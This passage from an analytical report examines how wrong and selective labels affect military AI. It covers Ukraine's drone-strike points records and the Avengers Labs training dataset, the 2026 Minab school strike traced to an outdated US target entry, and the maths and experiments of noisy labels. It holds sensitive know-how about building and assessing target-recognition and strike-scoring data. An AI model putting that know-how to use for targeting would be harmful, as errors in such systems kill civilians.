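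These labels are selective because the records cover only targets that crews chose to attack. A program that learned from them which targets matter most would partly be learning the point values the ministry had set in the past. On 4 December 2026, the ministry announced that air defence units would earn five times as many points for a jet-powered attack drone as for an ordinary one. If confirmed hits on jet drones rise, an analyst will need to know when the points changed to interpret the increase. A developer could try to correct for such changes using the complete history of point values, but would otherwise have to guess.

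### Avengers Labs

The points records describe what happened to a target, while Avengers Labs, a platform built by the team behind DELTA, is for training software to recognise targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform* that the platform contains 5 million annotated frames. These are single images from battlefield video with objects marked, including tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones.

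The ministry describes two main uses for models trained on the frames. A drone can steer itself through the final stage of an attack after an operator has picked the target, or it can enter an area, find a target by itself and act "in accordance with the mission logic". An identity error is more serious in the second case, because no operator has to look at the target first.

Strike videos almost certainly feed this collection. Most of the frames come from DELTA, where units upload their claims. Fedorov said the frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights and had already been used to train DELTA's detectors, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. DroneXL (2026) describes his offer to allies in March as access to "millions of strike videos", and UNITED24 Media reports that footage of attacks on soldiers and vehicles has become training data. None of these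 accounts establishes whether the images come with the checkers' verdicts, such as "destroyed".

Like Maven's first models, these detectors need only labels such as "tank", which an annotator can usually take from the picture, and not the verdicts in the points records. Errors in those records should therefore do little harm to Avengers, except where a decoy or misidentified vehicle has the wrong identity label in both the records and the training data. The choice of footage probably matters more, since crews who fly where they can earn points will film some kinds of target and terrain far more than others.

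Another risk comes from the detector's own output. Andreasen describes a process in which Avengers shows an alert beside a video feed, and a person then classifies the object and publishes it to DELTA. Andreasen says the reviewer classifies only as far as the evidence allows and can choose "unknown", an option the Patriot's scorers didn't have. But if such records later become training data, they will contain more of the vehicles that Avengers detected than of those it missed. A developer could guard against this by having people search some of the video without the alerts.

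The ministry's announcements describe the dataset's size and contents, but not who marked the frames, whether more than one person checked each frame, or how often annotators disagreed.

### The 70 percent figure

The ministry says that Avengers detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time, but does not say what it measured this against. "All enemy targets" can't be literally right, because nobody has a list of every Russian vehicle, including those under trees or in barns. Andreasen's version is more plausible: the system identifies 70 percent of the vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes.

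Avengers may process only a small part of the available video. The ministry says it handles more than 100,000 streams a month, while DELTA carries more than 75,000 a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If a stream means the same thing in both figures, Avengers processes fewer than one in 20.

Even for processed video, someone has to decide which targets were visible. The 70 percent was probably scored against frames that people had marked, so it would measure agreement with the annotators. A camouflaged gun that both the annotators and the software missed would not lower the score.

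The meaning of the 70 percent figure also depends on what is counted. In October 2025, the then defence minister described it as accuracy for "unique equipment units", according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). This probably means that each vehicle counts once, however many frames it appears in. If a vehicle appeared in 50 independent frames and the software had a chance *p* of spotting it in each, the chance of finding it at least once would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which reaches 70 percent when *p* is only 2.4 percent. The true value of *p* must be much higher, because real frames are far from independent and a tank hidden in one is usually hidden in the next. But 70 percent accuracy per vehicle would still mean something very different from 70 percent per frame.

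The ministry has not given a false-alarm rate with the figure either. Software that finds 70 percent of vehicles is useful if most of its alerts are right, but exhausting to use if it flags 20 tractors for every tank. The figure has also stayed the same since October 2025, when night detection was still in development. The ministry now says the system works day and night, so the figure may be an old result.

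### Who can train on the data

The Ukrainian government set the rules for access to Avengers Labs in March 2026, allowing Ukrainian companies and partner countries to apply. In April Ukraine agreed to share data from DELTA with Germany, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). On 24 August Britain became the first foreign country to get access to the platform itself. Ninety-two British companies applied and 12 got in. Denmark's military AI centre got access in November.

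Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine removes identifying details from the dataset, delays its release, and makes British firms work inside a secure system from which they can't download the data. These precautions are sensible in a war, but they make it harder for outsiders to check the labels. Any systematic labeling error would spread to every company and country that trains on the same frames.

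The data may also be poorly suited to some uses. The British government expects the first technology from the partnership to protect a military base from "protestors and hostile actors". Janes reports that the project combines Ukrainian data with fibre-optic cables that act as sensors. Data on soldiers at the front is a poor guide to how protesters behave at a base's fence, so the developers would also need British examples.

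Ukraine runs a separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which it built with the American company Palantir. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI models* that the companies use it mainly to train interceptor drones on visual and thermal images of aerial targets. Labels for these targets should be more reliable than labels for people on the ground, because a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, has a distinctive shape and no civilian use.

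Approved users in Ukraine, the United States and other NATO countries can also get a third collection, drawn from 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage. UNITED24 Media reports that it is meant to shorten training by "eliminating manual validation". But a buyer who skips validation depends entirely on the labels that came with the footage.

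## An out-of-date target record in the 2026 Iran war

Ukrainian drone crews report on vehicles they have just attacked, but for fixed targets such as bases and factories, armed forces depend on database entries that may be many years old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American records still described the building as a naval facility.

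Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor lowered Iran's official toll from 168 to 156 in April. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine to the defense secretary refers to a school on the "lists of verified targets", so the missiles apparently hit where planners had aimed them.

### From naval base to school

The building was once inside the perimeter of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the country's armed forces. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis, describe how it was separated from the base. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation, adds the details for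 2018.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall goes up between the building and the base |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The school gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes that the site has changed |
| 2022 | More walls separate a neighbouring clinic from the base |

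The school was also easy to find online. Reuters found that it had a website with years of photographs of pupils, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, and it appeared in a local business listing.

The analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Planners choosing targets therefore never saw the note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. At least two American intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database.

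The missing link is only part of the explanation, because staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. In his letter, Senator Kaine complains that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Military staff also ignored warnings in the database that the information was old, according to a CNN report that Sgourdou (2026) summarised for HuffPost Greece.

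The New York Times reported that planners had used seven-year-old imagery. But an image from 2019 should have shown a school, since the play area was already visible in 2017. If the reported age is right, either the image was too coarse or nobody examined it for signs that the building's use had changed, and newer images would not have fixed the second problem.

### A label that expired

Most wrong labels in earlier wars were wrong from the start, such as a fuel lorry recorded as a Scud launcher, but the Minab label may once have been right. According to The New York Times (2026), the preliminary military inquiry found that the school building had formerly been part of the base. That doesn't prove that the Guards ever used the building itself for military purposes. By Erfan's summary, Bloomberg reported that the school was built on land belonging to the compound.

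Out-of-date labels accumulate unless somebody looks for them. Suppose a share *r* of listed buildings changes to civilian use each year and nobody updates the entries. After *t* years, the share of wrong entries is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

If one building in 200 changes each year, about 3.4 percent of entries are wrong after seven years and 9.5 percent after 20. A 20-year period is realistic, because some American target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

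The errors are also systematic. They are concentrated among the oldest entries, in places analysts rarely look, and in towns growing around old bases. If the database is quicker to add military sites than to remove them, the errors will also tend to mark civilian sites as military.

A developer who trains software on such a database could avoid some of the damage by pairing each label with an image from the time it was assigned. An old picture of the Minab compound labeled "naval base" may be a correct example, but a new picture with that label would teach the program that a football pitch and painted walls belong to a naval base. This method depends on accurate dates. If each revalidation gives an entry a new date, a label from before 2013 can look as though it was assigned last year.

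### An ageing database and its late replacement

The target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is supposed to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020, more than five years before the strike.

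When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson described the agency's analysis in general terms as thorough. The reply doesn't address the problem at Minab, where an analyst noticed the change but there was no way to pass the information on.

MARS might have helped by linking the analyst's note to the target entry. Someone would still have to decide which of two conflicting entries is right, and an automated system could produce many more conflicts than the staff have time to settle.

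### Three thousand targets

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and more than 3,000 in the first days. Nobody has published the share of database entries that were out of date. The table shows what different shares would mean for 3,000 targets, assuming that the errors are independent of each other:

| Share of targets with an out-of-date identity | Expected number among 3,000 | Chance of at least one | Expected number if a review catches nine in ten |
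|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 26% | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 95% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 30 | Nearly 100% | 3 |
| 3% | 90 | Nearly 100% | 9 |

A database that is 99.9 percent right would still put about three wrong buildings on the list. To have an even chance of listing no wrong buildings, the database could have no more than about one wrong entry in 4,300. Many of the wrong entries would be for empty or demolished buildings, where a strike wastes a missile and may kill nobody. The harm comes from the few entries for buildings that have become schools, clinics or homes. At Minab, a single wrong entry led to more than 150 deaths.

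Fixed sites are the easiest targets to check because they don't move. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare an entry with a recent image and a public map, 3,000 entries take 1,500 hours, or just under four weeks for ten people. According to Erfan, the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February, so the military would have had to check the entries routinely beforehand.

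American doctrine includes an optional check, called target vetting, on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting.

### What investigators found, and the part played by AI

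The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October, so its findings are known only through officials who spoke anonymously. According to The New York Times, the preliminary inquiry concluded that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the DIA.

Officials involved in the later, fuller review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is overstated, because these officials also named other causes and the Pentagon has not officially blamed anything.

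It is fairly well established that Central Command used the Maven Smart System, the current form of the software that began as Project Maven. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture, and suggested which unit should attack a target and how. Inside Maven, Anthropic's AI model Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Air Force Times. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Air Force Times credits the software with hundreds of sets of coordinates.

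It is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude proposed the school, how highly they ranked it, or whether anyone checked the target after the software processed it. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI had identified the school as a target, and were still waiting for an official explanation later that month.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former military officials blamed people and the data they had curated. Crootof blames the Pentagon's targeting process, and adds that AI lets bad data produce bad results at unprecedented speed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism.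 Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

The strongest evidence for this view is that the mistake predates the software's role in the campaign. The wall was up by 2016, and the analyst wrote the note in 2019. Staff then had years to correct the entry without any pressure from an AI system or a war.

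The officials who mentioned AI were talking about the last chance to catch the error. Maven had cut the work on proposed targets from hours to minutes. Someone who spent an hour examining the Minab site would probably have found the school's website. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. If they checked less carefully because of this, the software contributed to the strike even though it did not choose the target.

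Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests that the check had been technically possible, but not that anyone had asked Palantir for it before the war.

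According to the Pentagon figures usually cited about Maven's accuracy, the system identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures have little to do with Minab, where no program had to recognise anything in a picture because the database already contained a label for the site.

Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, writes in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that people validated the strike using satellite images and intelligence reviews. He offers this as evidence that humans remain in control, but a reviewer who consults the same outdated entry and image as the software adds no independent evidence. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar argument, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,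 critics warn* (2026).

### Who would find the other errors

Minab is the only strike in this war for which officials have described an out-of-date target record. One case among 3,000 targets would be a rate of about 0.03 percent, but that counts only the errors people found, and the real rate could be higher if they did not look hard for others.

The Pentagon had recently cut most of the staff who would do that work. It hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after adopting a plan in 2022, according to Crootof. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the staff by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 in the department. Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties went from ten people to one. Erfan reports that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

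The cuts matter at least as much after a strike. During the war against the Islamic State, the military assessed about 70 reports of civilian casualties a month. One person would have to assess more than three every working day to keep up.

The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities in Iran. Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into all 39 cases. He said that only Minab correlated with an American strike and that no American munitions were involved in the other 38. Airwars also records this denial in its file on another incident.

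Cooper may be right about most of the 38. Israel was also bombing Iran, and comparing a place and date with American strike logs doesn't take long. But the same kind of comparison had failed in the war against the Islamic State because the logs had gaps. The public has not seen the evidence behind Cooper's answer, and a weekend is a very short time to check 39 sites when the inquiry into one of them took months.

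At the same hearing, 80 days after the strike, Cooper called the school "an active IRGC base". He may have meant that it stood beside one, but if he meant it literally, he was repeating the database's error.

The error at Minab came to light quickly because so many children died and because journalists and researchers had video of a Tomahawk and pictures of its fragments. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. President Trump nevertheless said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. An outside investigating team gave its findings to Central Command in April, but in early July the Pentagon had still not asked the DIA for its own review, Egypt Independent reports. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed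 a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

Airwars lists the number of civilian deaths the United States has conceded at Minab as "none". Anyone who took outcome labels from official American statements would therefore record one of the military's deadliest mistakes as having killed no civilians.

### Damage claims about Iran

The DIA, whose data led planners to the school, also judges what strikes have achieved. After the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". According to Egypt Independent, an early DIA review undercut that claim by estimating that the attack had set the nuclear programme back by months. The CIA director said soon after that Iran would need years to rebuild.

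Part of this disagreement comes from the difference between physical and functional damage. "Obliterated" describes the buildings, while "months" and "years" are estimates of how long Iran would need to recover.

The administration later fired the DIA's director. Even if the damage review was not the reason, other analysts had grounds to suspect it was, and to worry about their own jobs when an assessment contradicts the president. Such pressure would bias damage labels toward overstating the damage, as the pilots' overclaiming did.

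The best-known figures for the 2026 war are counts of targets hit, not targets destroyed, so they can't be checked against a damage assessment in the same way. The first day's total presumably includes the school.

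## What wrong labels do to a trained model

One wrong record can mislead the people who rely on it, as the entry for the school in Minab did. A program trained on thousands of such records also learns any pattern in the mistakes. Nobody has published a study measuring this harm with real combat labels. But the arithmetic of label errors is fairly simple, and researchers have deliberately put wrong labels on radar images, radio signals and pictures of galaxies to see what happens.

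### The same error rates everywhere

Suppose a program estimates the probability that a strike destroyed its target. Let *p* be the true probability for strikes of a certain kind, *a* the false-positive label rate and *b* the false-negative label rate, and suppose that *a* and *b* are the same for every kind of strike. A strike can enter the records as "destroyed" in two ways. It may have destroyed the target and have a correct record, which has a probability of (1 − *b*)*p*, or it may have failed and have a wrong record, which has a probability of *a*(1 − *p*). A program with plenty of examples learns the sum of the two, *q*:

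*q* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *a*

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same formula for any classifier with two categories.

With *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, the formula becomes *q* = 0.65*p* + 0.30. A strike that certainly failed gets a score of 30 percent, and one that certainly succeeded gets 95 percent. To find the true probability at which the score reaches 50 percent, set *q* to 0.5 and solve for *p*:

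*p* = (0.5 − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31

A user who accepts every score above 50 percent is therefore accepting cases with a true probability of only 31 percent. The program gives no sign of this, because its scores match the records it learned from. The shift can go either way:

| False-positive label rate | False-negative label rate | True probability when the score reaches 50% |
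|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 5% | 31% |
| 5% | 30% | 69% |
| 60% | 5% | None: every case scores above 50% |
| 0% | 94% | None: no case scores above 6% |

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that the 50 percent cut-off does not move when the two error rates are equal and below one half, as in the first row.

The last row comes from the American air war against the Islamic State. If one strike in ten killed civilians, the coalition's records missed about 94 percent of those strikes. A program trained on those records would give a score of 3 percent to a strike with a 50 percent chance of killing a civilian. The 3 percent figure assumes that the coalition missed deaths equally often everywhere, which it did not.

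If the error rates are fixed and *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, label errors don't change the ranking of cases. Whenever *p* rises, *q* rises too, so the most likely kill still gets the highest score. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) describes it as well known that such errors change only the cut-off. If *a* and *b* add up to exactly 1, every case gets the same score, and if they add up to more than 1, the ranking reverses.

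Random label errors do not change the expected ranking of rival programs, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Suppose 20 percent of labels are wrong at random. A program that is wrong about 10 percent of cases will disagree with 26 percent of the labels (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1), and one that is wrong about 20 percent will disagree with 32 percent. Both programs look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks higher.

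Even this mild kind of error makes real differences harder to detect. In the example with *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, any difference in success rate between two groups of strikes shrinks to 65 percent of its true size. If both groups have close to an even chance of success, a developer would need roughly twice as many examples to detect it.

### Error rates that depend on the case

In the wars covered here, the error rates were rarely the same everywhere. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives a general equation in which they vary with the features of the case, *x*. For two categories it becomes:

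*q*(*x*) = (1 − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*))*p*(*x*) + *a*(*x*)

A trained model can score two kinds of case differently because the truth differs or because the records are less accurate for one of them. Its training data contains only the recorded labels, not the true ones, so it can't distinguish between these two causes.

The photographs that Butt analysed in 1941 give an idea of how large this effect can be. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, two in three came within five miles of it at French ports, but only one in ten over the Ruhr. The table assumes that 60 and 65 percent of crews claimed an attack, because Butt's fractions don't include those shares. It also assumes that every crew that reached the target reported doing so.

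| | French ports | Ruhr |
|---|---|---|
| Crews sent | 100 | 100 |
| Crews that claimed an attack (assumed) | 60 | 65 |
| Crews that came within five miles | 40 | 6 or 7 |
| False-positive label rate | 33% | 63% |

A program trained on the crews' claims would score the Ruhr raids at 65 percent and the port raids at 60 percent, although crews reached the ports about six times as often. It would have learned how readily crews claimed success. Different claim rates would change the scores, but the program would always rank the raids by those rates.

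Much research on wrong labels avoids this problem by assumption. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that most work restricts the errors in some way, and itself adopts the common restriction that, for every kind of case, the most likely recorded label is also the most likely true one. The crews' claims break this rule even when averaged over all flights. About one in five of all the bombers sent out came within five miles of the target, compared with one in three of those whose crews claimed an attack, so about 60 percent of crews must have claimed one. The most likely record was therefore "attacked", even though most aircraft had not come within five miles of the target.

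Even when the rule holds, wrong labels can change how a program ranks cases. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that if a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other categories, the error rate can vary from case to case without changing the most probable category for each one. But suppose a vehicle filmed at night has a 90 percent chance of being a tank, and 40 percent of night labels are wrong. Another vehicle, filmed by day, has a 70 percent chance of being a tank, and 5 percent of day labels are wrong. The program scores the first vehicle at 58 percent and the second at 68 percent. It labels both as tanks, but ranks the second above the first, even though the first is more likely to be a tank.

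The overall error rate of a dataset is a poor guide to how much the errors harm a model. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the model may perform almost as well as if they were all correct. If all of the errors are among the 20 percent of images taken at night, half of the night labels are wrong. If the dataset has two classes and half of the night images in each are mislabeled, the night labels contain no information about which class an image belongs to.

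### Labels only for the cases someone chose

So far, every case has had a label, right or wrong. But a strike archive has labels only for the targets somebody struck. These selective labels can mislead a program even if every one of them is correct.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the same problem using the example of bail. A judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. Nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so a program that predicts missed court dates can learn only from defendants who were released.

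*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions that allow a researcher to fill this gap. Among cases that look alike in the records, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of going either way. If the decision-maker saw something that the records lack, the data may provide only a range of possible answers. Strike decisions will often meet neither condition. An analyst may have read an intercepted message that is not stored with the drone image, and some places are off limits, so the data contain no strikes on them.

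In a hypothetical example, every label is correct. Analysts strike ordinary-looking houses only when they have strong intelligence from another source, but they often strike houses with guard posts based on appearance alone.

| | Ordinary-looking houses | Houses with guard posts |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Held fighters | 100 (1%) | 300 (30%) |
| Struck | 60 | 600 |
| Struck and held fighters | 50 (83% of those struck) | 240 (40% of those struck) |

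A program trained only on the images and the results of strikes would learn that a house without guard posts is twice as likely to hold fighters as a house with them, when it is actually 30 times less likely. The odds that a struck house holds fighters equal the odds for all houses multiplied by how much likelier a strike is when fighters are there. For houses without guard posts, the overall odds are 1 to 99. Analysts struck 50 percent of those with fighters and about 0.1 percent of the rest, a ratio of 495, which raises the odds to 5 to 1 among struck houses. These higher odds come from the quality of the analysts' other intelligence, but the program would link them to the look of the house.

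A similar reversal has appeared in medical data. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. All the training patients had undergone a catheter examination of their heart arteries. The researchers measured the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among examined patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients whom doctors had not sent for tests, they scored 0.381 to 0.478, so the patients they ranked higher tended to be at lower risk.

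The explanation is similar to the one for the houses. Some heart disease leaves no trace on an ECG, and doctors examine a patient with a normal ECG mainly when something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease among examined patients. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on single diagnoses, using a separate group of patients. Models trained on types of heart attack that show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. The model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored 0.310.

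The comparison between tested and untested patients is imperfect because untested patients had no artery results. The researchers instead counted serious cardiac events within 30 days, which can have other causes. But a poor substitute would normally pull the score towards 0.5, not below it. The researchers also ran a simulation in which 70 percent of the disease was invisible to the model. They calculated the best possible scores for the tested group instead of training a program, and the failure still appeared once testing became selective enough. More data from tested patients would therefore not have helped.

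The difference between diagnoses resembles the difference between "truck", which an image can settle, and "militant", which it can't.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest using decisions on which experts consistently agree, which works only if the experts are right when they agree.

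### When the results decide where to look next

A program's output can also determine which cases get labels in the next round. Suppose soldiers search 60 houses for weapons in one district and 40 in another, and 10 percent of the houses in each district contain some. The soldiers never miss a weapon (*b* = 0), but they record a find in 30 percent of the houses that have none (*a* = 0.30), perhaps because they count tools or hunting rifles. In both districts, they record a find in 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 37 percent, of searches.

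The records then list about 22 finds in the first district and 15 in the second, although the true numbers are 6 and 4. The first district has 60 percent of the recorded finds, which seems to justify having sent it 60 percent of the searches. If the planner now moves ten searches to the leading district in every round, the gap widens:

| Round | Searches (first / second district) | Recorded finds (first / second district) |
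|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 22 / 15 |
| 2 | 70 / 30 | 26 / 11 |
| 3 | 80 / 20 | 30 / 7 |
| 4 | 90 / 10 | 33 / 4 |
| 5 | 100 / 0 | 37 / 0 |

By the fifth round the second district appears to have no weapons, and no new record can correct this because nobody is searching there. The false finds make the problem look far bigger than it is, which strengthens the case for more searches. They did not cause the imbalance, since true finds alone would also split 60 to 40.

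A planner who divided finds by searches in the first round would see 37 percent in both districts and have no reason to favour either. This method fails if the districts' error rates differ. Suppose the second district has weapons in 20 percent of its houses, but its search teams are more careful and record false finds in only 10 percent of houses without weapons. Its recorded rate is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 28 percent. The first district looks worse, at 37 percent, even though it has half as many weapons.

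The best-known analysis of such loops, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), models a single officer who patrols two areas. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls determines which area the officer visits. The ball goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it. When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to each settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the officer eventually spends all the time in the area with the higher rate.

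Ensign and colleagues assumed that officers record crimes truthfully. If the records are false, the same mathematics applies to the recorded rates, so all the searches in the weapons example would end up in the first district, even though it has fewer weapons.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers are sent. If one area has a crime rate of 10 percent and another has 20, a fair split, in proportion to their crime rates, would give the first area a third of the visits. If the system gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' finds, the paper's formula gives that area about 27 percent, compared with none if the system uses only officers' finds. The nearest wartime equivalent may be reports of civilian deaths from relatives and groups such as Airwars, which don't depend on where the military was looking. No public evidence shows that a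 military system has developed such a loop, but armed forces rarely disclose how they retrain their software.

### Experiments with spoiled labels

The formulas apply to a program trained on unlimited examples. Real programs learn from limited data, usually with a neural network, which has so many adjustable settings that it can memorise individual wrong labels. Three experiments measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping some on purpose.

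In *DeepShadows*, Tanoglidis, Ćiprijanović and Drlica-Wagner (2020) trained a network on 30,000 telescope images to tell faint galaxies from artefacts such as stray starlight. They then flipped 1, 5, 10 or 33 percent of the training labels at random and retrained the network. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, only slightly more than it had changed when they divided the images differently between training and testing. They concluded, as earlier work had, that networks are fairly robust to wrong labels.

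The results for radio signals were much less reassuring. In *SEI-SHIELD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify which of several radios of the same model had sent a signal, based on tiny imperfections in the hardware. They used two datasets, one with 16 transmitters and one with four, and flipped up to 60 percent of the training labels at random while keeping the test labels correct.

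The third experiment is the closest to targeting. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, used a standard collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, with 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training in each experiment, without any special protection against wrong labels:

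| Labels flipped at random | Galaxies (2 categories) | Radios (16 transmitters) | Radios (4 transmitters) | Military vehicles (10 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 99.7% | 98.3% | Not reported |
| 10% | 90.9% | 78.3% | 86.9% | Not tested |
| 20% | Not tested | 77.7% | 67.8% | 86.4% |
| 30% (galaxies 33%) | 88.3% | 77.2% | 77.6% | Not tested |
| 40% | Not tested | 60.5% | 62.6% | 77.9% |
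| 60% | Not tested | 41.9% | 40.3% | 54.9% |

With 10 percent of labels wrong, the galaxy network lost one point of accuracy and the 16-transmitter radio network lost 21. One likely reason is that the galaxy network had more data, with about 15,000 training images for each category compared with 900 signals for each transmitter. The galaxy researchers also used strong safeguards against memorising. When Zhang and colleagues added a modest safeguard to the radio network, label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less certain answers, accuracy with 10 percent wrong labels rose from 78 to 95 percent.

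The radio figures are erratic because the researchers ran each test with a single random seed. With four transmitters, accuracy went up ten points when the share of wrong labels rose from 20 to 30 percent, which can't be a real benefit of the added errors. Differences of a few points between neighbouring rows therefore mean little, though the overall decline is clear.

The vehicle tests used ten types, with 80 percent of the labels flipped at random. The correct label was still the most common one for each type, at 20 percent against about 9 percent for each wrong label, so a program with unlimited examples would learn the right answers. With limited data, ordinary training reached only 29 percent accuracy.

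Fu and colleagues also swapped labels between vehicles that look alike, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks. At a label error rate of 20 percent, these swaps did less harm than random flips, leaving accuracy at 94.5 percent. At 40 percent, the two kinds of error were about equally harmful.

### How random flips differ from combat errors

Most of these tests flipped labels at random. In their survey *Deep Active Learning in the Presence of Label Noise*, Mots'oehli and Baek (2023) call errors that ignore the category the easiest kind to generate. Such errors are a poor imitation of wartime records, in which mistakes were concentrated over the Ruhr, around decoys and in towns that reporters could not reach. Tanoglidis and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own result. They also tried flipping labels in only one direction, which made little difference. But they still chose the images at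 random, whereas people tend to mislabel particular kinds of object, such as very faint or very compact ones.

The look-alike swaps are closer to real mistakes, since pilots in Normandy and Iraq reported troop carriers as tanks. But Fu and colleagues swapped the labels at the same rate in all conditions, so their test doesn't cover pilots who confuse the two vehicles only in smoke.

The distinction matters most for methods designed to cope with wrong labels. These methods can look very effective. Fu and colleagues' method stayed 98 percent accurate with 40 percent random flips and 91 percent accurate with 40 percent look-alike swaps. Networks tend to learn correct labels faster than wrong ones, so the method treats slowly learned examples as suspect and replaces their labels with its own predictions. Zhang and colleagues' method compares each signal with the 20 most similar signals and sets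 it aside if too few of them share its label.

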